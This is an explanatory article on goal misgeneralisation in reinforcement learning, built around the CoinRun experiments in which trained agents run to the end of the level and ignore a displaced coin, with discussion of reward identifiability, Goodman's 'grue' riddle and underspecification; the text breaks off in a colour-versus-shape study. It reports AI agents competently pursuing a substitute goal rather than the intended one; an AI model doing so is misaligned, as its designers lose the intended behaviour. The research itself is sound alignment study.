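# When a feature accompanies reward in every training level, is it part of the task or a spurious cue?

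## The CoinRun example and the question it raises

In machine learning, a spurious cue is a feature that predicts success during training but that the trained system should not pursue or rely on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) cites the case of a program for classifying photographs of skin lesions that was more likely to label a lesion malignant when a ruler appeared in the picture. A ruler does not make a lesion dangerous, and training photographs that showed rulers beside harmless moles would have counted against the cue. The problem is harder when two features occur together in every training example. No result from training then favours one over the other, and it is no longer obvious what makes one part of the task and the other a spurious cue.

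The standard illustration is CoinRun, a simple video game. In every training level, a coin lies at the far right end. Agents trained on these levels tend to run to the end even when the coin is somewhere else, and researchers commonly say they have learned the wrong goal. Whether that description is right depends on what makes the coin the goal. Possible standards, which can disagree, include the intention of the person who designed the training, the range of situations the agent will meet afterwards, and the causal structure of the game, meaning which feature brings about the reward.

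### Basic terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent, here a program that controls a game character, repeatedly receives an observation and takes an action. Its policy, usually a neural network in current work, is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on the observation. A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action, and the reward function is the rule, usually a piece of code, that assigns it. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

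One attempt at the game, from the starting position to the end, is an episode. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ under a reward function $R$ as the average discounted total of its rewards:

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]$$

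Here $r_t$ is the reward that $R$ assigns at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the ways the episode could go, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The CoinRun experiments below mostly concern agents with $\gamma = 0.999$. At that setting a coin collected after 50 steps counts for about 95 per cent of its value, and a coin collected after 500 steps for about 61 per cent, so training favours policies that are quick as well as successful.

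A level is one playable environment with its own layout. An agent that trains on only a few levels can memorise them, so many researchers now use procedural generation, in which a program called the level generator builds an almost unlimited number of different levels from random numbers. The generator also determines which features occur together. The levels used in training, and how often each kind occurs, make up the training distribution. The levels the agent meets afterwards make up the deployment distribution.

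It also helps to distinguish the reward function from the reward record, meaning the rewards the agent actually received in training. The function defines rewards for every possible level, including levels the generator never produced, but training uses only the record.

### The game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on unseen levels. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character. Two small squares painted on the image show the character's horizontal and vertical speed. Because the view moves with the character, the far end of a long level may not be visible at the start, so even an agent pursuing only the coin would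 begin by running right.

The only reward is a fixed positive amount for collecting the coin, so reaching the end of the level earns nothing in itself. The episode stops when the character collects the coin, when it hits an obstacle and dies, or after 1,000 steps. Each level has a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles. The generator always places the coin on the same side of the level.

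Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. With 100 training levels, the smaller of two network designs scored about 99 per cent on those levels and 67 per cent on new ones. With an unlimited supply, the larger design scored about 98 per cent on both. These results show that agents can learn to handle unfamiliar terrain, but not whether they were heading for the coin or for the end of the level. The coin lay at the far end of the test levels too, so a policy that ran to the end and ignored the coin could have scored just as well.

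The designers' description of the task mentions both the coin and its location. They write that the goal is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level", and OpenAI's public announcement, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, repeats the phrase. The natural reading is that the coin is the goal and the end of the level is where to find it, but the designers did not have to decide whether a coin in the middle of a level would count, because there were no such levels. VentureBeat's article, *OpenAI's CoinRun tests the adaptability of reinforcement learning agents*, shifted the emphasis, describing "a single reward at the end of each level".

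### The displaced coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it earned a reward of 10. They then tested the agents, without further training, on levels with the coin at a random accessible spot. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The behaviour was the same across ten training runs with different random seeds.

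The agents did collect some coins. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the experiment, notes that a character moving right sometimes runs or jumps into the coin by accident, so the number of coins collected is hard to interpret without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues found that the trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that cannot see it would. This suggests that the agents mostly ignored the coin, though perhaps not entirely.

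The team also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, from zero to 20 per cent. A share of 2 per cent, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000, greatly reduced the number of test episodes in which the agent missed the coin and ran to the end. A reader commenting on the post by jbkjr and Langosco estimated that about a third of the failures remained. Larger shares reduced the failures further.

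A training level with a displaced coin is a distinguishing level, because the coin is not at the end of the level and pursuing one earns a different reward from pursuing the other. When the share of distinguishing levels is zero, the coin and the end of the level are perfectly confounded. A coin-seeker, which goes to the coin wherever it is, then behaves the same throughout training as an end-runner, which goes to the end of the level. A short proof shows that the reward record cannot distinguish these two policies.

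"The end of the level" is a loose description of what the agents pursued. An agent might have learned to move right, or to approach the tall wall that closes every level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall". The network also has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. The critic's estimate was highest when the character was touching the wall, before passing through it, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The same training run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin in one network, rightward movement in the policy and the wall in the critic. Training had not separated these two features from each other or from the coin.

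### What later replications found

Later work has confirmed the main result and, on the whole, weakened the case that the agent is still drawn to the coin at all. In the replication by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun earned nearly identical rewards over 1,000 episodes whether the coin was visible or not. In their *CoinRun videos*, the character dodges monsters, reaches the end and stays there until time runs out, earning zero reward.

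*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that an agent trained on the same scale as the original collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. This was only slightly more often than a crude policy that cycled at random between three ways of moving right, which collected it in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues consider it plausible that the difference of 3.63 percentage points reflects the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also show an episode in which the character jumps up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin remains visible behind it.

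One possible explanation is that the network barely registers the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes a second policy trained to decide when an end-running agent should hand control to an expert. When this second policy received the raw image, it called the expert in 11.4 per cent of the steps with a coin present and in none of the steps without one. When it received only the agent's internal features, it called the expert in 6.1 per cent of the steps with a coin and 13.4 per cent of those without, and its calls seemed to depend on nearby ledges. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since a second policy may fail to use information that is there. Using different tools on a different trained model, jbkjr and Langosco had found signs of some sensitivity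 to coins, though it varied with the context.

The 2 per cent figure for the remedy is not a general threshold. Shah and colleagues made a milder change to every training level, spreading coins evenly over the rightmost fifth, and this was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three similar maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Standard training needed a share of around 10 per cent in two of the games and around 1 per cent in the other to teach the intended goal. With smaller shares, the agents still followed the substitute goal, even though some of the rewards they received were evidence against it. A regularity that holds in nearly every level can therefore mislead an agent much as one that holds in every level does, although the exceptions leave evidence of the difference in the reward record.

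### The definition of goal misgeneralisation

The name for this behaviour is goal misgeneralisation: an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. The opposite case is a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck, dies or acts at random. Langosco and colleagues make the distinction formal by comparing two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes through a test level:

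$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

Here $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ is the probability of the path if the agent were pursuing some goal, averaged over candidate reward functions $R$ with prior weights $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$. Similarly, $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ is an average over "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules of response without a goal. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the test is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ is on average greater than $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$. In a test on artificial paths in a small grid world, the method assigned a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed to a path that led to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to a path that imitated a loss of competence.

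Shah and colleagues offer a broader definition that also covers systems outside reinforcement learning. The system must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring out the right behaviour. Its actual behaviour must fit some other goal but not the intended one.

Both definitions require an intended goal as an input. Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" to mean the reward function from training, applied to levels that training did not contain. For CoinRun this seems unproblematic. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, describes the goal as correctly specified because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. That is true of the reward function in every level, wherever the coin lies. Within the training levels, however, the agent also receives a reward if and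 only if it reaches the end, so the two statements differ only in levels that the agent never played.

Researchers are more cautious where the designer's intention is less obvious. In one of their maze experiments, which set colour against shape, Langosco and colleagues diagnose goal misgeneralisation only if the designer meant one and not the other. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attaches the same condition. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) look more broadly at "goal generalisation", meaning how an agent's training carries over to unfamiliar environments. This can be studied without first deciding which way of carrying over is correct.

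### Why call this regularity spurious?

Any competent agent relies on regularities that held throughout its training. A CoinRun agent relies on platforms bearing the character's weight and on jumps always covering the same distance. Nobody proposes to train this reliance away, and an agent without it could hardly play. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so that link was just as reliable. If the coin's position is a spurious cue and the other regularities are part of knowing the game, the difference between them must be something other than the strength of the correlation.

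Pong is a less clear-cut example. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found a correlation of 99.6 per cent between their vertical positions. The paper also reports that an agent which easily beat this opponent could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden. It treats this as the same kind of misalignment as in CoinRun. Yet in ordinary Pong the opponent is always on the screen, and an engineer who knew that the game would never change might regard the opponent's paddle as a perfectly good source of information.

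The usual definitions of a spurious correlation do not settle such disagreements, because they assume that someone has already decided which features are relevant to the task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a paper on agents that call tools such as web search, defines a policy as exhibiting a spurious correlation when some attribute of a question makes a tool call more likely than the "task-relevant features" alone would warrant. This definition can be used for measurement once those features have been listed, but the disagreement about CoinRun is over whether the end of the level belongs on the list.

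### Four test cases

Intention, deployment and causal structure all seem to favour the coin in CoinRun, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Comparing the original with three hypothetical variants helps to separate them.

The coin lies at the end of every training level, and the reward function returns a reward when the character touches it. In a level with the coin halfway along, an agent that seeks the coin earns the reward, but one that runs to the end earns nothing. The designers mention the coin first when they describe the task, but they also mention the end.

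Suppose a finishing tape hangs across the line at the end of every training level, and a sensor in the tape triggers the reward when the character breaks it. The designer wants the character to cross the line, and chose the sensor because a broken tape is easy to detect. If the tape hangs halfway along a later level, a policy that heads for the tape earns the reward, while one that passes under it and crosses the line earns nothing. The tape has the same role in producing reward as the coin in CoinRun, but here the designer wants the character to reach the end of the level.

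Gravity is the same in every training level. The agent relies on it to time every jump but does not pursue it. In a level with half the gravity, the character would probably overshoot the platforms and die. Most observers would call that a limit on the agent's skill rather than a response to a spurious cue, even though training never varied gravity, just as it never separated the coin from the end of the level.

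Suppose a decorative lamp stands beside every coin. Touching it gives no reward, and removing it would not change the reward for any action. The lamp could still help an agent, for instance if it is brighter than the coin and easier to see. An agent might use the lamp to find the coin, or it might go to the lamp and touch the coin on arrival. These behaviours look the same in training. Some existing experiments are similar. *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a task in which the agent must pick up a ball of a given colour while a box stands next to the right ball, next to a wrong one or is absent, and it classes the box as an irrelevant distraction. In one of the mazes built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the agent is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that nearly always lies on a dish. Agents reliably went for the cheese once levels with the cheese and the dish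 apart made up only about 1 per cent of training.

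## What the reward leaves undecided

When researchers say that CoinRun rewards the agent for collecting the coin, "the reward" can mean the numbers the agent received in training, the average reward over the levels it might have played, or the code that produced the numbers. If the coin is always at the end of the level, only the code distinguishes collecting the coin from reaching the end.

### Three senses of "the reward"

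For a CoinRun agent, the reward record is a very long list of zeros with an occasional 10.

The expected return on the training distribution is an average over all the levels that the generator could produce, each weighted by its probability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write it as

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[V^R(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

where $\Lambda$ is the training distribution. Training aims to make this average as high as possible, and the record serves as a sample from which to estimate it.

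The reward function covers more cases than either. A programmer could build a level with the coin halfway along, run the code and see what reward it gives.

Suppose the generator displaces the coin in one level in 100,000, and the designers draw 100,000 levels for training. The chance that none of them has a displaced coin is $(1-0.00001)^{100{,}000}$, or about 37 per cent. In that case the record contains no displaced coins, but the expected return still includes them. If the generator never displaces the coin, the expected return doesn't include displaced coins either, and only the code determines how much reward one gives.

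### Two reward functions and one trained agent

Let $R_{\rm coin}$ be a reward function that gives 10 when the character first touches the coin. Let $R_{\rm end}$ be one that gives 10 when the character first enters the space just in front of the end wall. Nothing else earns a reward under either function, and the episode stops when the reward arrives. In every training level the coin fills the space in front of the wall, so touching the coin and entering the space are the same event at the same step. For every policy $\pi$, good or bad, and every training level $\theta$,

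$$V^{R_{\rm coin}}(\pi;\theta)=V^{R_{\rm end}}(\pi;\theta)$$

The averages over the training distribution are therefore also equal. A coin-seeker and an end-runner behave alike in these levels, so they earn the same return under either function.

Now suppose two engineers run the same training program with the same random seed, one using $R_{\rm coin}$ and the other $R_{\rm end}$. The seed fixes the initial weights of the network, the order of the levels and the random choices among actions. Both runs start with the same network in the same level, so the character makes the same first move, and both functions return the same number. The training algorithm works only from observations, actions and rewards, so it makes the same adjustment to both networks. The same reasoning applies to every later step, and after 200 million steps the two networks have identical weights. (Parallel hardware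 can introduce small rounding differences, but these would also appear between two runs with $R_{\rm coin}$.)

If this network runs past a displaced coin to the end of the level, it earns nothing under $R_{\rm coin}$ and full reward under $R_{\rm end}$. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, with the training reward function as the intended objective, therefore applies to the agent trained with $R_{\rm coin}$ but not to the one trained with $R_{\rm end}$, even though the agents are identical and everything that happened to them in training was the same.

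Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly take as given which goal is the true one. They call a level non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal, or proxy, is also optimal for the true goal. This condition is weaker than the equality above because it concerns only the best policies. It also runs only from the proxy to the true goal, because they want to know whether training discourages pursuit of the proxy. With $R_{\rm coin}$ and $R_{\rm end}$, every training level is non-distinguishing whichever function we call the true goal, so the training levels don't determine which one it is.

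### What a perfect reasoner could infer

A cleverer learner might seem able to get more out of the record. Bayes's theorem shows that it could not. Let $D$ stand for the rewards received in any number of ordinary levels, together with what the agent observed and did there. The odds between the two reward functions after training are

$$\frac{P(R_{\rm coin}\mid D)}{P(R_{\rm end}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid R_{\rm coin})}{P(D\mid R_{\rm end})}\times\frac{P(R_{\rm coin})}{P(R_{\rm end})}$$

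The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds before any evidence. The fraction before it compares how probable the record is under each function. It equals 1 because both functions imply the same rewards in every ordinary level. A learner that starts with odds of four to one in favour of the coin therefore still has those odds after 100,000 ordinary levels.

Confidence in $R_{\rm coin}$ can rise during training even though the training data don't favor it over $R_{\rm end}$. Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.4 for $R_{\rm coin}$, 0.1 for $R_{\rm end}$ and 0.5 for various other functions, such as one that rewards jumping over monsters. Training rules out the others, and the first two probabilities rise to 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio between them is still 4 to 1, as it was before training.

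This calculation assumes that the choice of levels is not evidence about the reward function. Someone who knew how people design games might disagree, since a designer who wanted to reward reaching the end would have little reason to draw a coin there. That may be a good argument, but it relies on knowledge of designers rather than on the rewards.

A single distinguishing level can change the odds completely. If the coin lies halfway along and the character receives 10 on touching it, $R_{\rm end}$ is ruled out. If the signal were wrong 1 per cent of the time, the same observation would multiply the odds against $R_{\rm end}$ by 99, from 4:1 to 396:1. The character has to get far enough for the functions to give different rewards. If it falls into lava before reaching the coin, both give zero and the odds don't change.

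One such level also distinguishes only between these two functions. A third function that rewards whichever the character reaches first, the coin or the end, would have given the same 10. To rule that out, the learner would need an episode in which the character passes the coin without touching it, reaches the end and receives no reward.

Levels with a displaced coin but no reward signal do not change the odds between $R_{\rm coin}$ and $R_{\rm end}$. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent with an algorithm called ACE, which kept learning in levels with displaced coins but received no reward information there. They report that the agent generalised to pursuing the coin. Both functions fit every reward the agent received, so the choice of the coin must have come from the algorithm's design or from the images.

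### Rarely broken and never broken

The Bayesian argument sets a limit on what any learner can infer. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm may infer much less, because it learns from differences in return, which can be very small.

Suppose a share $e$ of the training levels has the coin somewhere other than the end, and the reward function is $R_{\rm coin}$. Leave discounting aside, and assume that both policies always survive. The coin-seeker earns 10 in every level. The end-runner earns 10 in the ordinary levels, and it also touches the coin by chance in a share $q$ of the others. The coin-seeker's advantage in expected return is

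$$10-\left[10(1-e)+10\,e\,q\right]=10\times e\times(1-q)$$

A reasonable round figure for $q$ is 0.5, which is close to the success rate of the crude rightward-moving policy that Armstrong and colleagues tested. The advantage then depends on the share of distinguishing levels as follows.

| Share of levels with a displaced coin ($e$) | Number in 100,000 levels | Coin-seeker's advantage ($q=0.5$) |
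|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 2 per cent | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 per cent | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 per cent | 1 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a share of 2 per cent, the end-runner earns an average of 9.9, while the coin-seeker earns 10. A coin-seeker that died in one level in a hundred would also average 9.9, so a small difference in skill at avoiding monsters could cancel the coin-seeker's advantage. Langosco and colleagues nevertheless found that a 2 per cent share greatly improved CoinRun agents.

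Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of the point. They rescale rewards so that returns lie between 0 and 1, and assume that training finds a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and does badly on the true goal. The theorem establishes only that this outcome is possible, and its likelihood depends on which near-optimal policies the training algorithm tends to find.

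The coin-seeker's advantage shrinks smoothly towards zero as $e$ does, but a regularity with no exceptions still differs in kind from one with very few. For any positive $e$, the coin-seeker has the higher expected return, so the failure to find it is a failure of optimisation, which longer training, more levels or a better algorithm could in principle correct. When $e$ is zero, the two policies have the same expected return, and an algorithm that optimised perfectly could produce either.

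Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a different training method, in which an adversary, a program that selects training levels, concentrates on those where the policy has high regret. Regret is the gap between the policy's expected return in a level and the best return achievable there. An agent that ignores the true goal has high regret in distinguishing levels, so the adversary tends to choose these more often than the generator would. The strongest version could also alter existing levels and calculate the best possible return exactly. It largely prevented goal misgeneralisation in all three of their maze games at every positive share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. Ordinary training had needed between 1 and 10 per cent.

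When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, an adversary that could only replay levels from the generator had nothing to amplify. A variant that could edit levels still succeeded if its edits could move the rewarded object away from its proxy. It ran the reward function on levels that the generator would never have produced, which assumes that the reward code is correct on those levels. If the code had contained $R_{\rm end}$, the same method would have sought out levels where coin-seekers do badly and trained an agent that runs to the end of the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume a reliable reward signal in distinguishing levels, and they note that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

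### Results on reward identifiability

Researchers had studied a closely related problem for two decades before the CoinRun experiments. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes an expert's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function that the expert is maximising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified "degeneracy" as a key difficulty, meaning that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because all policies do equally well under it.

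Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide it into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability covers the all-zero function and changes of scale, such as counting a reward in cents instead of dollars. No experiment can remove it, but changes of scale don't affect behaviour. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments can eliminate this second kind with a small number of experiments. The ambiguity between $R_{\rm coin}$ and $R_{\rm end}$ is experimental, and observing behaviour in a distinguishing level would resolve it.

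Variety among training levels is not enough to determine what the reward is for. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), recovering a reward function requires at least two experts who share it and act in environments that are "different enough". The 100,000 levels of CoinRun differ in terrain, length and monster placement, but all of them have the coin at the end. An agent can learn to jump from these levels, but it can't learn from them whether the reward is for reaching the coin or for reaching the end of the level.

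A CoinRun agent receives the reward directly, unlike an observer of an expert, but this still leaves the reward function partly undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) contains a theorem about a learner that knows the exact return of every path that could occur from the environment's possible starting states, which is far more than any real agent learns. Even with that knowledge, the reward function could still vary in two ways.

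One is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that equals zero at the start. The additions cancel over a whole path, so returns and optimal policies stay the same. The other is that rewards may take any value on transitions that no path from a starting state can reach.

CoinRun fits this framework if the generator's choice of level counts as part of the starting state. Levels with a displaced coin are then unreachable, and $R_{\rm coin}$ and $R_{\rm end}$ differ only in those levels. Even complete knowledge of the returns would not determine which one is correct.

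Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the agent will be used. Skalse and colleagues write that ambiguity causes no problem if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same result in the intended application. If the agent will only play levels from the training generator, $R_{\rm coin}$ and $R_{\rm end}$ have the same optimal policies. If it will face very different states, no guarantee is possible, and the outcome depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

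Skalse and colleagues also find that ambiguous rewards can cause problems even without new states, when the learner knows only average rewards. For example, an action might lead to a red door or a blue door with equal probability and earn 5 on average. The red door could be worth 10 and the blue door nothing, or the reverse. If the action leads to the red door nine times in ten in a later environment, its average reward becomes 9 in the first case and 1 in the second.

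Two papers from 2026 reach the same limits under more general conditions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* stresses that if two reward functions produce the same distribution of data, no estimator that uses only those data can separate them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the analysis to continuous states and actions, where the reward is determined only up to potential shaping and changes on events that have probability zero under the expert's behaviour. That probability must be exactly zero, so the second exception covers a regularity that never breaks but not one that breaks rarely.

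### Goodman's "grue" and the limits of the comparison

Philosophers know the general difficulty from Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Suppose that every emerald examined before some time $t$ is green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives his definition of a new word, "grue", which applies to a thing if it is green and someone examines it before $t$, or if it is blue and nobody does. The emeralds examined so far are therefore all grue as well as green, so they fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two generalisations disagree about the colour of any emerald first examined after $t$.

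Whether "grue" or "green" needs a time in its definition depends on the language one starts from. Goodman paired "grue" with "bleen", which describes things that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise. We therefore can't reject "grue" on the ground that it mentions a time and "green" does not.

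The riddle applies to reward functions in general. For example, one function rewards reaching the coin in every level played before next year and reaching the end of the level from then on. It fits every reward received so far, and it would still fit if the designers added a million levels with displaced coins before then. Such levels can eliminate $R_{\rm end}$, but some rival that agrees with $R_{\rm coin}$ on all the levels played so far will always remain.

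Goodman's solution to the choice between "green" and "grue" does not settle whether the task is to collect the coin or to reach the end of the level. He proposed that people rightly prefer predicates that are better entrenched, meaning those that have featured more often in past predictions. "Green" has a long history of such use, which "grue" lacks. But collecting a coin and reaching the end are both familiar aims in video games, and neither is an artificial construction. When two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence and neither has the better entrenched predicate, Goodman classed them as "nonprojectible", so his theory gives no grounds for choosing between them.

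The two cases also differ in practice, because nobody can examine an emerald after $t$ until $t$ has passed, while a programmer can move the coin in an afternoon. The coin and the end of the level coincided because of how one level generator was built, and its designers could easily have separated them.

Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, points to a further disanalogy. He argues that Goodman's riddle depends on a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies, which holds only in contrived cases. Where it holds, the two descriptions may be different notations for the same facts. "Coin" and "end of the level" have no such symmetry. A coin is an object that can lie anywhere, while the end is a place fixed by the layout, and anyone could build a level where $R_{\rm coin}$ and $R_{\rm end}$ return different numbers. But knowing that the two functions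 differ does not tell a learner which one produced its rewards.

Recent work on the riddle does not supply the missing evidence either. Neth's *Random Emeralds* gives a reason to assign "all emeralds are grue" a low prior probability. If the emeralds are a random sample, and their colour is independent of when someone observes them, then every ordering of a given number of green and blue emeralds is equally probable. Only one ordering, with all the green ones first, fits the grue hypothesis. The hypothesis therefore has a probability of at most 1 in 252 for ten emeralds, five of them green, and at most 1 in 15,504 for twenty emeralds, five of them green. No such limit applies to "all emeralds are green".

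The argument depends on random sampling, and the CoinRun levels are not a random sample from any collection that includes displaced coins. If they were, some displaced coins would probably have turned up in training. Random sampling from the generator supports expecting the next level from that generator to have its coin at the end too, but it does not indicate what the reward would be if the coin were somewhere else. Neth restricts the argument to favourable conditions. He sees nothing paradoxical in having no reason to expect the next emerald to be green if the emeralds came from a shady broker who was also taking bets on its colour.

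Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, argues more broadly from the same equality of likelihoods that any reason to prefer green to grue must rest on assumptions about the world that go beyond past observations, for example that emeralds share a physical structure that determines their colour. He rejects entrenchment for this reason, since a record of how people have used a word describes only the past. He also denies that simplicity is evidence in its own right, because when a simpler hypothesis is more probable, some fact about the subject makes it so. Running right may well be a simpler rule for a network to learn than finding a coin, but on Sober's view that alone would be no evidence that the reward is for reaching the end.

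## What trained agents follow when reward does not decide

When the training rewards are consistent with several ways of responding to a new level, the network's inductive bias determines which one it follows. This bias comes from the network's architecture, the encoding of its input, its random initial weights, and its optimiser, the rule for turning each error into a change in the weights. Engineers often choose these for reasons unrelated to the bias they produce.

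### A learner with two weights

A very small learner is enough to show how this works. Suppose it predicts reward from two inputs, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. In training both inputs are on together or off together, and the reward, rescaled, is 1 when they are on. If "on" is coded as 1 for both, training requires only that

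$$w_{\rm coin}+w_{\rm end}=1$$

Weights of 1 and 0 satisfy this, as do 0 and 1 and any other pair that sums to 1. Gradient descent, the standard optimiser, changes each weight in proportion to its input. If both weights start at 0, they rise together and stop at 0.5 each. If the weight for the end starts at 0.5 and the other at 0, each rises by 0.25, so they finish at 0.75 and 0.25.

If an engineer codes the coin as 2 instead of 1, which is like drawing it brighter, its weight grows twice as fast and each unit of that weight counts double in the prediction. An optimiser that changed every weight by the same amount at each step would give yet another result.

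| Set-up | Predicted reward, coin alone | Predicted reward, end alone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal coding, weights start at zero | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal coding, weight for the end starts at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Coin coded as 2, weights start at zero | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Coin coded as 2, equal-sized weight changes | 0.67 | 0.33 |

All four learners predict the reward perfectly in every training level. Their architecture limits how they can differ. For example, a learner with no input for the coin could only learn about the end of the level.

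Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, either because they depend on simpler features or because the agent comes across them more often. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that, for a large class of training methods, if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the other goal in new conditions. The lemma shows only that this may happen. Finding out which feature a given kind of agent will follow takes experiments, because real networks have millions of weights and nobody can work out the answer by hand.

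### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These models may still behave very differently on other kinds of data.

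To test for this, the team trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies performed almost identically on ordinary test photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs only weakly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

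Language models gave similar results. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, from five different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times on tasks such as judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. The models had similar accuracy on the sentence task but varied substantially in how much they relied on gender stereotypes.

The same paper contrasts underspecification with what it calls structural failure. In one case it cites, a program for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. Because the marks helped predict the diagnosis, a program that ignored them would have scored worse in training, so all well-trained copies should share the defect. With underspecification, a model that avoids the unwanted cue scores just as well, so copies may differ in whether they rely on it.

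Perfectly confounded features are an extreme case of underspecification, yet all ten CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level. A strong enough inductive bias can lead every seed to the same behavior. So although variation between seeds is good evidence that training allowed more than one behavior, agreement between them is not evidence that it allowed only one.

### Colour and shape

Brown and Young studied two confounded features, colour and shape. Their agents learned to reach an object in a small maze, earning 1 for reaching it and losing 0.1 for every other step. The object always had the same colour and shape, for example a red cross. The maze held no other object, so "go to red things", "go to crosses" and "go to any object" all earned the same reward.

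Brown and Young trained one agent for each of 12 combinations of colour and shape, then continued training copies of each on a second object, which made 108 agents in all. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first. An agent's "preference" here means only how often it reached one object before the other.

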